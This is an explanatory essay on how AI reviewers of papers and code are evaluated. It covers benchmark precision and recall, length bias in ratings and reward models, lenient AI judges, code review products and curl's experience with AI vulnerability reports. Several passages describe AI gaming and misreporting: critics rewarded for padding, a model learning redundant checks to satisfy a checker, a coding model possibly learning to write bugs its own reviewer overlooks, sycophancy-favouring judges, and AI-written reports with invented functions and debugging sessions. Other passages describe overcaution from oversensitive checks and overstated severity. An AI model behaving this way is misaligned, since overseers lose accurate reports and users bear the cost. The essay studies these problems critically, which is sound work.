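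Kim and colleagues attribute most of the incorrect comments to not knowing the field's conventions, losing track of long documents, and being too harsh. But when the scientists criticized a comment for harshness or for ignoring conventions, they often conceded that it was correct. One called a comment "harsh, but correct". Those comments describe something real but overstate its severity, as CriticGPT did with its warnings about the `/safedir` program. Of the three faults, only losing track of the paper regularly produces hallucinated problems. The counts reflect what the scientists chose to write about, which may differ from how often each fault occurred.

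### PeerReview Bench

Repeating 469 hours of expert work for every new model would be impractical, so Kim and colleagues built an automatic version called PeerReview Bench. It uses 78 of the 82 papers and measures precision and recall. Precision is the share of an AI reviewer's comments that an AI judge considers fully positive. Recall is the share of the human reviewers' fully positive comments that the AI reviewer also raised. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

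To get a perfect F1, an AI reviewer would have to reproduce every good human comment and add nothing incorrect or minor. The average paper has ten good human comments, so a reviewer limited to five comments will usually miss many of them.

| AI reviewer | Comments per paper | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.4 | 75.5% | 38.4% | 50.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.7 | 71.5% | 39.0% | 50.5 |
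| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4.6 | 76.8% | 35.5% | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.1 | 88.9% | 32.3% | 47.4 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 4.2 | 53.4% | 37.7% | 44.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.6 | 93.8% | 26.6% | 41.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.3 | 59.6% | 13.9% | 22.6 |
| GPT-5.4, up to 15 comments | 7.4 | 95.5% | 42.3% | 58.6 |

The newer model in each family scored lower than the older one under the five-comment limit. GPT-5.4 was more precise than GPT-5.2 but made fewer comments and missed more. With a limit of 15, it made about twice as many comments, and its recall rose by 16 percentage points with no loss of precision. It had not used all five comments under the lower limit, so the higher limit may have helped partly because it encouraged the model to report more.

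That apparent exception to the trade-off depends on the AI judge, which seems to be too lenient. The scientists rated 60.0% of GPT-5.2's comments as fully positive, while its precision on the benchmark is 88.9%. The figures are 53.1% and 75.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, and 50.2% and 53.4% for Gemini 3.0 Pro. The benchmark used new reviews and slightly fewer papers, but this is unlikely to explain the large gaps for GPT-5.2 and Claude. If precision were taken from the scientists' ratings, the F1 scores would be about 45 for Claude, 43 for Gemini and 42 for GPT-5.2.

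Kim and colleagues tested three possible judges on comments that two scientists had rated. The judges agreed with a scientist about as often as another scientist did. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, agreed on correctness 87.9% of the time and on significance 56.7% of the time. But since most comments are correct, a judge can agree often and still miss many of the incorrect ones. GPT-5.4 accepted 13 of the 36 comments that both scientists had rejected, and AI reviewers had written 10 of those 13. Kim and colleagues found that it tended to accept comments written in precise technical language. It also rejected 41 comments that both scientists had accepted, 29 of them by humans, who often wrote more informally.

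The same bias appears when GPT-5.4 acts as a filter that removes every comment it doesn't consider fully positive. On 53 papers, three AI reviews contained an average of 7.5 comments that the scientists rated fully positive and 5.2 that they didn't. The filter removed 1.6 of the fully positive comments and 1.7 of the others. It was more discriminating with three human reviews, where it removed 9.3 of the 14.6 other comments, but it still removed 4.7 of the 11.2 fully positive ones, or about two-fifths.

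The judge's leniency also matters when comparing products. Kim and colleagues built a review tool on GPT-5.4, and Carnegie Mellon University promotes it by citing the 95.5% precision in the last row of the table. OpenAIReview, which made 18.6 comments per paper, had a precision of 57.6% and a recall of 41.0%. The large gap in precision suggests that their tool's shorter reviews contain less noise, but Kim and colleagues also designed the test, and the two tools used different models.

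The recall figures have a separate weakness because they depend on human reviews, which *CoCoReviewBench* warns contain both mistakes and omissions. PeerReview Bench addresses the mistakes by keeping only the human comments that scientists rated fully positive, but it can't add the problems that reviewers missed. An AI reviewer that found the half-second pause in the wireless patch's code would get no credit for recall, because no human reviewer had raised it. Its precision could also fall with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Two scientists had rated Gemini's comment about the pause correct, significant and well supported, but GPT-5.4 rejected it on the grounds that the authors might have used different code in their experiments.

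## How readers rate whole critiques

In the study by Kim and colleagues, scientists judged one comment at a time. It is simpler to ask a reader to rate the whole critique, weighing missed flaws against false alarms. But an overall rating can also depend on things unrelated to flaws, such as length, and a critic trained on such ratings learns from those too.

### A trial with padded reviews

*Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023; published in *PLOS ONE* in 2025) tested whether length alone raises a review's rating. The researchers took ten human reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS 2022, a large machine learning conference, and wrote a longer version of each without improving its content. They added introductory sentences, repeated the summary in other sections, copied in the paper's abstract and wrote out the answers to multiple-choice questions. In one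 review, they expanded the opening of an objection from "Training efficiency" to "The second con in my opinion is regarding the training efficiency." The padding increased the average length from 268 words to 755.

The 458 raters had all reviewed or overseen other papers at the conference and knew the subject area. Each read one paper and one version of its review. The researchers assigned the version at random and didn't mention that they were studying length. Raters scored overall quality from 1 to 7, where 4 meant good but unremarkable. They also rated their agreement with four statements about the review from −2 to 2.

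The padded reviews averaged 4.29 and the originals 3.73. A randomly chosen rating of a padded review was higher than one of an original 64% of the time, counting ties as half. Padding raised ratings most for the statement that the review covers all the required aspects, by 0.83 points. It added 0.37 for constructiveness, 0.31 for how well the review supported its claims and 0.25 for understanding of the paper. Meta-reviewers, who oversee other reviewers, also gave padded reviews higher overall ratings, but the difference was smaller (0.39 points, against 0.58 for ordinary reviewers).

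The rating form may partly explain the coverage result. Its instructions were to look for comments on the paper's soundness, presentation and contribution. The padded reviews included the reviewer's multiple-choice marks on such points, written out as full sentences, and raters may have counted those sentences as comments.

Ratings also respond to substance. Goldberg and colleagues cite a 1998 test in which editors rated reviews of a fictitious manuscript with known flaws, and the ratings rose somewhat with the number of flaws the reviewer had reported. Their trial covers only ten reviews, all written by people, and the raters knew they were taking part in a study. Because the padding contained no new objections, the trial shows that readers reward filler but does not show whether they reward nitpicks or hallucinated problems.

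### What a reward model learns from such ratings

A reward model gives each critique a score, and training usually adjusts the scores to predict which critiques raters choose in comparisons. The usual formula is the Elo formula with e in place of 10 and no division by 400. If raters prefer the padded version of a critique 64% of the time, its best-fitting score is about 0.58 higher. CriticGPT's 62.8% win rate over unaided people on natural bugs likewise corresponds to a gap of 0.52. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI's raters saw critiques side by side, where padding is easier to notice. But if the two gaps are even roughly similar, training strongly rewards padding, since a critic can add filler to any critique more easily than it can find another real flaw.

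More raters would not solve this. When two raters in the NeurIPS study ranked the same two reviews, they chose opposite winners about 30% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Goldberg and colleagues fitted a model that splits each rating into the review's quality, the rater's general leniency and the rater's reaction to that review. Its estimates imply that quality accounts for only about 34% of the variation in single ratings by outside reviewers. Averaging five raters would raise that to about 72%. However, "quality" in this model means whatever the raters have in common, so if they all like long reviews, length counts as quality.

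Experiments with ordinary answers show how far training can take this bias towards length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained small language models with RLHF on three sets of preferences. On one set, which contained answers to open-ended questions, training more than doubled the average length. Among answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained, compared with 27% and 53% on the other two sets. The researchers then replaced the reward model with a rule that scored answers only by how close they came to a target length. Models trained with this rule beat the starting model about as often as those trained with the real reward model (56% and 58% of comparisons, respectively, on the question-answering set). However, language models judged these comparisons, and they may favour length themselves.

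Developers have since tried to remove the bias, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models short correct answers, long correct answers and wrong answers to school mathematics questions. An older model favoured long answers. Several newer ones, trained on data chosen to remove that preference, penalised long answers and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Such a model might score a brief critique that misses the main flaw above a long one that finds it. Testing is needed to tell whether a particular reward model favours or penalises length.

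Scoring against a checklist can still favor longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a study in which about 90% of the checklist's weight was on things an answer should contain, and longer answers satisfied more of those items. Items about things an answer should avoid showed no such link with length. A checklist for critiques would also favor longer ones if it gave credit for each flaw mentioned and deducted little for nitpicks.

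Language models that stand in for human raters vary too. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four LLM judges chose the longer of two summaries in about 74% of decided pairs, although the difference averaged only 13 or 14 words. The judges may have preferred length itself, or the extra words may have added useful content. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates these explanations by adding filler to some answers and cutting others short. Three of its five judges favoured the answers with filler, while Claude rated them lower. All five could usually tell a complete answer from one that had been cut short, so an inability to recognise quality doesn't fully explain why three of them preferred filler.

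### The AAAI-26 survey

The AI reviews at AAAI-26 had readers with more at stake. The conference clearly labelled each AI review, which gave no score or recommendation, and showed it alongside at least two human reviews. Biswas and colleagues then invited authors and committee members to fill in a questionnaire about each review, whether by AI or by a person. They received 5,834 responses. Respondents marked their agreement with each statement from −2 to 2, and the table compares the average answers:

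| Statement about the review | AI reviews compared with human reviews |
|---|---|
| It accurately identified technical errors | 0.67 better |
| It raised points I had not considered | 0.61 better |
| It gave useful suggestions on presentation | 0.54 better |
| It gave useful suggestions on research design | 0.49 better |
| It was thorough | 0.48 better |
| It overemphasised minor issues | 0.38 worse |
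| It made technical errors itself | 0.22 worse |
| Its suggestions were wrong or unhelpful | 0.11 worse |

Readers thought the AI caught more real flaws but also raised more nitpicks and more false objections. The nitpicks bothered them more than the false objections.

Overall, 53.9% of respondents considered the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Among committee members, 46.6% said the AI had found problems that a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% said it had missed points that a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. The AI may rarely have found anything decisive, or its points may mostly have matched what the reviewers already thought. The figure also depends on people noticing and admitting that a review had influenced them.

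The survey has several weaknesses as a comparison. Participation was voluntary, and authors submitted only 575 responses about AI reviews, covering at most 2.5% of the 22,977 papers. All respondents knew which review was the AI's, so their opinions about AI could have pushed the ratings up or down. Of the respondents, 57.8% said they had expected the AI reviews to be useful.

The pooled averages also mix authors and committee members in different proportions. Authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. Suppose authors gave every review an average of 0.2 for thoroughness and committee members gave every review 0.8, whether a human or an AI wrote it. The AI reviews would then average 0.63 and the human ones 0.41, a gap of 0.22 even though neither group rated the AI reviews higher. Biswas and colleagues compared the groups separately and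 found that both preferred the AI reviews overall, so the mix can't be the only explanation. But the figures in the table are not simple averages of the two groups' preferences.

Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. One likely reason is that an author's rating depends partly on whether the review favours their paper, as well as on the quality of its comments. Goldberg and colleagues compared 418 pairs of ratings in which an author had rated one review that recommended accepting their paper and one that recommended rejecting it. Although the two reviews in each pair were of similar length and other readers had given them similar ratings, the authors rated the favourable review 1.4 points higher on the 7-point scale. At AAAI-26, only the human reviewers scored the papers, so an author who was angry about a low score could blame only a human review.

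A critic trained on authors' ratings might therefore learn to go easy on their work. Using LLM judges instead wouldn't obviously help. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), LLM judges favoured sycophantic answers about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

### Why length wins ratings and draws complaints

Some AAAI-26 respondents also wrote comments, 320 of which were usable. The most common complaint was that the AI judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly. Others complained that it dwelt on minor issues or that its reviews were long enough to make extra work. One author, who otherwise praised the review, said it leaned toward "exhaustive checklists rather than contextual prioritization". Dissatisfied people are more likely to comment, so these remarks don't show how common the complaints were. But developers have similar complaints about AI code review. In *Level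 Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 53% reported comments that were too wordy or complex.

This result is compatible with the padding trial, in which longer reviews got higher ratings, partly because the questions were different. The NeurIPS form covered four virtues and had no question about length or minor issues. The AAAI-26 questionnaire included a direct question about minor issues and room for complaints. Where the questions overlap, the answers agree, since readers thought that padded reviews covered more and that the AI's long reviews were more thorough. The AI reviews may really have been more thorough. The system caught more planted errors than a single prompt did in the SPECS test, but the survey can't separate real thoroughness from the appearance of it.

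The readers also had different tasks. A rater in the trial only had to read one review and mark it. An author at AAAI-26 had to decide which objections to answer and which to fix, and a committee member had to read the AI review as well as the human ones, so long reviews took up more of their time.

Nitpicks also make more work than padding. A reader can skim a repeated abstract, but an author may feel obliged to reply to a trivial objection or run another experiment to address it. A trial could test whether raters reward nitpicks and false objections too, by adding true but trivial objections to some reviews and false ones to others. Until someone runs one, a high overall rating is weak evidence that a long critique has few spurious comments. CriticGPT's rating form had separate questions about nitpicks, fake problems and conciseness, so it gives a better idea of what raters reward.

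### How errors affect the response to later alarms

A rating captures one moment, but people who use a critic every day also learn from its mistakes. Psychologists have studied this mostly with alarms, using Joachim Meyer's distinction between compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance, which is assuming that all is well when it doesn't. For a critique, compliance means acting on a comment, and reliance means not checking the parts of the work that the critic didn't comment on.

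The simplest expectation is that false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep up with a moving target while watching a gauge that was hard to read, and pressed a key if the gauge left its safe range. This happened in 40 of the 80 half-minute trials. Three of the four groups had an automatic alarm to help, and the two faulty alarms were each right in 60% of trials:

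| Alarm | Correct alarms | False alarms | Missed failures | Response time when a real alarm sounded | Skill at telling failures from normal readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.91 s | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.37 s | 2.61 |

(The time in the first row is for the same failures without an alarm. The last column is d′, a standard measure that rises as people confuse the two less often.)

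Misses affected only reliance. Students with the miss-prone alarm kept watching the gauge and caught 95% of the failures that the alarm missed, but they controlled the joystick less well. When the alarm did sound, they responded as fast as the group with a perfect alarm.

False alarms damaged both kinds of trust. Students whose alarm sometimes went off falsely took about four times as long to respond to a real alarm as students with a perfect one, apparently because they checked the gauge first. They also steered worse even while the alarm was silent, which was irrational because it never missed a failure. On the gauge task they did worse than students with no alarm. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people come to regard the whole system as unreliable.

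If critiques work the same way, false alarms would make readers slower to respond to correct comments too, and would also make them recheck passages the critic had rightly left alone. That is a reason not to set a critic to report everything it suspects. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, designers of safety alarms often set thresholds very low to avoid missing a critical event, but most of the resulting alarms are false, and operators become slower and less willing to respond.

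The evidence for this "cry wolf" effect is mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites driving studies in which people complied about equally often with warning systems with different false alarm rates. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) notes that most studies used difficult tasks, in which people may not notice a miss. It cites a study with easy tasks, in which misses and false alarms harmed trust about equally. By that reasoning, a hallucinated problem that a programmer can recognize as false would hurt a critic's reputation more than a missed bug that nobody discovers for months.

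The same paper describes a fault-detection experiment in which an AI sometimes missed a fault and highlighted a fault-free area at the same time. The two errors together did more harm than the sum of their separate harms. Critics often make both errors in one critique, and a false comment may draw the reader's attention away from the missed flaw.

Critiques also differ from alarms in giving reasons, so a reader can judge each comment on its argument even if the last three were wrong. The students in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues learned after every trial whether they had been right, whereas someone who acts on a false comment may never find out.

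### A test with AI code reviews

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, observed what developers do with an AI critique. They planted 48 issues in 12 small programs, ranging from duplicated code to logic errors, and 29 developers wrote 72 reviews of the programs. A third of the reviews started from scratch, a third from a review by GPT-4, and a third from a review that correctly listed every planted issue. The researchers had written the correct review themselves but told the developers it was automated.

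Developers kept an average of 89% of the issues that GPT-4 raised, and their reviews grew from 7.7 issues to 11.8. But they found no more of the planted issues than people working alone. The median was 50% in both cases. Two other developers rated the additional issues from GPT-4 as less severe on average than the planted ones.

Developers also relied heavily on GPT-4's reviews, probably too heavily. The reviews already contained 42% of the planted issues on average. If developers had searched the rest of the code as successfully as people working alone, they would have found about half of the remaining 58%, for a total of about 71%. Some of the issues GPT-4 missed may also have been harder for people to find, but judging by their comments, the developers seem to have searched less. Those who started from GPT-4's review mostly commented on the lines it had pointed out, while people working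 alone spread their comments more widely. In one program, GPT-4 overlooked a function that converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16.

Even the perfect review saved no time, because developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. It also left them no more confident in the result.

Each developer used GPT-4's review at most once, and Tufano and colleagues did not vary how many false alarms it contained. The experiment therefore shows how people treat an AI critique before they have seen many of its mistakes, not how their trust changes afterwards. The researchers suggest showing the AI review only after developers have submitted their own comments. Developers would then search the whole program before learning where the AI found problems.

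## AI reviewers in everyday use

Programmers can ignore or switch off an AI reviewer they find too noisy, so companies that build reviewers for everyday use have a strong reason to limit false alarms. Everyday use also produces evidence that most experiments can't, such as how often a comment leads someone to change their code. But very little of this evidence is about the flaws a reviewer missed.

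### OpenAI's Codex reviewer

By October 2025, the reviewer that Trębacz and colleagues trained for Codex was checking more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI, as well as the company's own. They gave up some recall for reliability, arguing that people bypass impractical safeguards, even technically sound ones.

Users can change how selective the reviewer is by giving it written instructions. These range from asking for only "the most critical and certain breaking issues" to asking for "as many findings as possible", and a team can save them in a project's AGENTS.md file. CriticGPT's length modifier was a numerical setting with a similar purpose.

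Most earlier AI reviewers saw only the changed lines and perhaps a little of the surrounding code. A change to one function may break another file that uses it, and a reviewer who sees only the change can't find that bug or rule it out. When GPT-5 could read the whole project and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, and training a model specifically for code review helped further. In SWR-Bench, however, a tool that could explore the whole project was no more precise than a simple prompt.

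Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the Codex reviewer's comments. The rest weren't all false alarms, since a programmer may agree with a comment but decide the problem isn't worth fixing. A change also doesn't prove that the comment was right, because Codex often helps make the change, and accepting a doubtful suggestion may then take less effort than checking it.

The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely. Of those comments, 46% led to a change, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both. However, in a separate test on problems that people had already confirmed, it found a larger share of the problems in human-written code than in Codex's code. Its recall on Codex's code also fell faster when it had less computation. Codex may have trouble detecting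 its own mistakes, or the mistakes left in its code may be harder to find.

### Stricter checks during training

Trębacz and colleagues accept oversensitive automatic checks while Codex is being trained to write code, to catch as many mistakes as possible. A training check can use extra information about the task, whereas a reviewer of ordinary code often has to guess what the programmer intended. A sensitive training check may therefore raise fewer false alarms than an equally sensitive check in everyday use.

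The argument works well if the false alarms are random. Suppose a checker rejects 80% of flawed programs and 20% of sound ones, and a model gets a reward of 1 if the checker accepts its program and 0 otherwise. The average reward is 0.8 for sound programs and 0.2 for flawed ones. With a stricter checker that rejects 95% of flawed programs and half of the sound ones, the averages are 0.5 for sound programs and 0.05 for flawed ones. In both cases the model gets more reward by writing sound programs.

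Training a model with an AI checker works less well if the checker's false alarms follow a pattern. Suppose a fifth of the sound programs leave out a redundant check of their input, and the checker rejects exactly those. A sound program then earns a reward of 1 with the redundant check and 0 without it, so the model will learn to add redundant checks everywhere. The checker will then have few sound programs left to reject, so its false alarm rate will fall while the code gets longer and clumsier.

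A checker's mistakes could plausibly follow a pattern. In 14% of the explanations that Jin and Chen sorted, a model had rejected a correct program because it added a requirement that wasn't in the task. A lenient checker may instead always overlook a certain kind of bug, and then nothing discourages the model it checks from producing that bug. How predictable a checker's mistakes are may therefore matter more than how many it makes.

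Trębacz and colleagues treat training a reviewer for people as a separate task because an oversensitive checker can make a model overcautious. They don't report an experiment comparing models trained with stricter and more lenient checks, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Because the same underlying model writes and reviews the code, it might learn to write bugs that its reviewer overlooks. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure this directly, so they track how often the reviewer finds problems worth acting on in Codex's code and in human code. That comparison could easily miss the problem. Suppose the reviewer used to comment on 100 bugs in Codex's code and people fixed half of them. If Codex learned to write 60 of those bugs in ways the reviewer missed, the reviewer would comment on only 40, and people might still fix half. The drop in comments would look like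 an improvement in the code.

Telling hidden bugs from better code would require finding the bugs another way, such as by tracking failures after release. Trębacz and colleagues say that fewer pull requests now need bug fixes after merging, which is some evidence that the reviewer reduces missed flaws, but they give no figures. They also warn that teams may come to treat a review without comments as a guarantee of safety.

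### Votes on single comments

The public version of OpenAIReview lets people like or dislike each comment on a research paper. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* covers thirteen weeks of use, in which the system, running on Claude Opus 4.6, completed 1,360 reviews of 1,100 papers. It made 27,587 comments, or about 20 per review, which received 407 likes and 283 dislikes. An LLM judge then sorted the disliked comments by the likely reason for the dislike:

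| Likely reason | Comments | Share of dislikes |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | 109 | 38.5% |
| Correct point that the author dismissed | 63 | 22.3% |
| Trivial nitpick | 49 | 17.3% |
| Unreasonable request for detail | 43 | 15.2% |
| Error in converting the paper to text | 18 | 6.4% |
| Unclear | 1 | 0.4% |

The researchers checked a sample of these labels by hand and found that some of the "correct" points were minor too. Hallucinated problems were more than twice as common as nitpicks here, while readers of the AI reviews at AAAI-26 complained more about nitpicks. This may be because people click "dislike" when a comment is wrong but skip one that is trivial.

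Only 2.5% of the comments received a vote. Dislikes made up 41% of the votes, and 1% of all comments were disliked. Neither figure is a good estimate of how many comments were bad, because people may vote only on comments that please or annoy them, and many probably never read all 20 comments.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the March 2026 launch announcement for its code reviewer, reports that the company's engineers marked less than 1% of the reviewer's findings as incorrect. OpenAIReview would also do well by that measure, since only 0.4% of its comments received a dislike that the judge attributed to a false positive. Anthropic doesn't say what share of the findings anyone marked at all, so its figure doesn't imply a precision of 99%.

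The product's design should improve precision. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, and a further step checks each suspected bug against how the code behaves to filter out false positives. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. The tool found problems in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, averaging 7.5 problems, and in 31% of those with fewer than 50, averaging 0.5. The number of problems it reports therefore varies with the size of the change, whereas the best tool in SWR-Bench made one or two comments almost regardless of how many flaws there were.

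Anthropic reports that 54% of its pull requests now get substantive review comments, up from 16%. A much larger share of changes now gets more than a quick look, but these figures don't show how many of the new comments describe bugs that would have caused harm.

Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation describes several ways to adjust the trade-off between catching more problems and raising doubtful or trivial ones. In the version that runs on a programmer's own computer, the low and medium effort settings report only the highest-confidence findings, while higher settings cover more and include less certain ones. The hosted version labels each finding as important, as a "nit" or as a bug that predates the change. A team can limit it to five nits per review, require it to cite a line of code for each claim about behaviour, or tell it to stop raising new nits after the first review. The last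 rule is meant to keep a one-line fix from going through repeated rounds of style comments.

### Comments marked as resolved

Many companies measure an AI reviewer by its resolution rate, the share of its comments that programmers mark as dealt with. One of the most detailed studies is *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024), about a GPT-4-based reviewer at Beko, a home appliance maker. The company required programmers to label every comment on changes to a project's main branch. Of 1,408 comments, they labelled 73.8% "resolved", which was supposed to mean they had made the suggested change. They labelled 21.3% "won't fix", for suggestions that were faulty or impossible to carry out, and closed the rest for other reasons.

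The resolution rate was 55% in one project and 90% in another, although both used the same tool. The difference may come from the code or from how each team used the labels. Cihan and colleagues acknowledge that some programmers may have clicked "resolved" without making a change. They counted about 1,040 resolved comments but only 157 commits (saved sets of changes) after comments by the tool or by people. One commit can settle several comments, and the two counts may not cover exactly the same pull requests, but the gap is large enough to raise doubts about the labels.

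The comments also took time. The tool made an average of 3.65 comments per pull request, while human reviewers made about 0.3 both before and after it was introduced. The average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes, although in one of the three projects it fell by about half. Most of the 22 developers who answered a survey thought the tool had slightly improved the code. But one wrote that "sometimes the mistakes it thinks it finds are not mistakes at all", and another complained that every fix led to another, increasingly redundant review.

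OpenAIReview's users could like or dislike comments and mark them as resolved. They resolved 24% of the comments they liked and 41% of those they disliked. Of the 214 resolved comments that had a vote, 116 were disliked. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* suggests that people used the resolved mark to dismiss comments as well as to show that they had fixed a problem. If so, judging an AI reviewer by the share of its comments that are resolved would count some dismissed comments in its favor.

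A programmer may try to fix a problem that a reviewer found and not succeed. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the example of a function that should reject any quantity of zero or less. A reviewer notices that it accepts −3. The programmer first reformats the line, which makes the comment look outdated but doesn't change what the code does. The next version rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. A third version moves the check to a helper function and correctly rejects both, but a later change to the helper lets zero through again.

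Alenezi built 441 histories of this kind from small Python programs and compared several rules for deciding whether a flaw was gone:

| The flaw counts as fixed when... | Versions with the flaw that the rule called fixed |
|---|---|
| The commented lines have changed | 73% |
| The reviewer's own example works, checked again after relevant changes | 37% |
| Three tests pass, with no checks after that | 30% |
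| Three tests pass, checked again after relevant changes | 11% |

These rates show that a change to the commented lines is weak evidence of a repair. They don't estimate how often real platforms make such mistakes, because the histories deliberately include partial repairs and flaws that return. Anthropic's reviewer can run again after each new version and close a comment when the problem is gone, which is closer to what Alenezi recommends. However, the same system then raises the objection and decides whether the programmer has resolved it.

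Even if repairs were recorded perfectly, a resolution rate would be better evidence of how people respond to a tool than of what share of its comments are right. A programmer can respond to a false objection with a harmless change, and the comment will count as a success. A valid comment can also remain unresolved, as with the 63 correct points that OpenAIReview's users apparently dismissed.

Asking programmers directly shows more clearly what went wrong, but these studies usually involve very few people. In *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (Ramesh, Bose and colleagues, 2025), nine experienced developers at the telecommunications company spent fifteen days using a reviewer built on small open models. Four said it saved them time. When asked what was lacking in unsatisfactory reviews, four said the reviews sometimes only explained the code, which wastes the reader's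 time even though it raises no false alarm. Three said the reviews concentrated on irrelevant matters, and two said they were factually wrong.

The Ericsson tool had found the planted bugs in all 15 code samples in an earlier test, which Ramesh and colleagues describe as relatively easy. That success evidently didn't guarantee that developers would find it useful. The models are now several generations old, but developers elsewhere have also worried about false positives, for example at the Swedish company WirelessCar in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025).

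### Overstated severity in security scanners

Security scanners have the added difficulty of deciding whether a bug is a vulnerability, meaning an attacker could exploit it. OpenAI built Codex Security to reduce false positives and exaggeration. It first describes what a program does, what it trusts and where it is exposed to attack. It then judges each suspected flaw against that description and, where possible, tries to reproduce the flaw in an isolated copy of the program.

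OpenAI reports that during the trial period the false positive rate fell by more than 50% and the rate of findings with overstated severity by more than 90%. It doesn't give the starting rates, so a halved false positive rate could be 5% (down from 10%) or 30% (down from 60%), and 30% would still annoy most users. In one month the scanner examined 1.2 million commits and reported 792 critical findings, about one per 1,500. OpenAI presents this as a sign of low noise, but a scanner that missed most critical flaws would also report few of them.

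The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have received AI-written vulnerability reports for years, and its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, publishes the outcomes. In 2025 and early 2026, many of the reports were made up. Stenberg examines one in the slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). The function it blamed didn't exist, the crash didn't happen, and the report's author or an AI had made up the debugging session offered as proof.

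According to LWN, a news site about open-source software, Stenberg required people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banning them didn't work because they could open new accounts. The project finally stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports at the start of February 2026.

The invented reports then became rare. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026) describes reports arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, almost all of them written with AI and most of them good. The project confirmed 15–16% as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI tools became common. In *ignore the slop* (October 2026), he called the invented reports "practically gone". It is unclear how much of the change came from better models and how much from ending the rewards, since both happened at about the same time.

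The remaining problem is mostly exaggeration. Two scans of curl by Anthropic's systems show this well. Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) describes a scan with the model Mythos in May, and *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) covers the results of a free Anthropic service for open-source projects in November:

| | Mythos, May | OSS Scanner, November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as vulnerabilities | 5 | 45 |
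| Confirmed as vulnerabilities | 1 | 5 |
| Real bugs but not vulnerabilities | 1 | 36 |
| Not bugs | 3 | 4 |
| Precision if only vulnerabilities count | 20% | 11% |
| Precision if any real bug counts | 40% | 91% |

The November scan looks worse than the May scan when only vulnerabilities are counted, but far better when all real bugs are included. Five reports are too few for a firm comparison, and the curl developers had raised their standard for vulnerabilities between the scans. Still, the November results clearly contain few hallucinated problems and many overstated ones. Stenberg concludes that the reports are of high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. Even the one finding the scanner rated as medium severity turned out to be low severity.

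One of the four false reports could have done harm. It had the situation backwards and recommended replacing correct code with a version that contained the vulnerability it warned about. A maintainer who trusted the other 41 reports might have accepted it.

The Mythos scan also listed about twenty problems that the model classed as ordinary bugs, with hardly any false positives. The scan was therefore reliable for bugs but not for vulnerabilities. The three false alarms among the reported vulnerabilities concerned shortcomings that curl's documentation already describes. To avoid them, the model would have had to take into account curl's commitments to its users as well as how the code behaves.

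Better reports have not reduced the work for curl's developers. A report that cites an invented function is easy to dismiss after a search for the function, but a plausible one can take hours or days to assess, and Stenberg notes in his slides that higher-quality reports take longer. The reports are also long, often hundreds of lines, and many describe problems that no user has encountered. In terms of the expected-value rule that Trębacz and colleagues use, comments are now more likely to be correct, but they take longer to check, and the saving from many of the fixes is small.

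Stenberg still wants the reports, because some describe real vulnerabilities and attackers can use the same tools. Before the Mythos scan, other AI scanners had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in less than a year, probably a dozen or more of them for confirmed vulnerabilities. He also says AI reviewers regularly catch bugs in pull requests before they enter the program.

Since late October, the curl project has asked people to report low- and medium-severity problems in public so that volunteers can help assess and fix them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg describes the main developers as overloaded and attributes the change entirely to the flood of reports. In the first week of December, Anthropic's scanner sent another 25 findings, all rated low severity. According to Stenberg's weekly update of December 5, 2026, the developers postponed them until after the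 next release.
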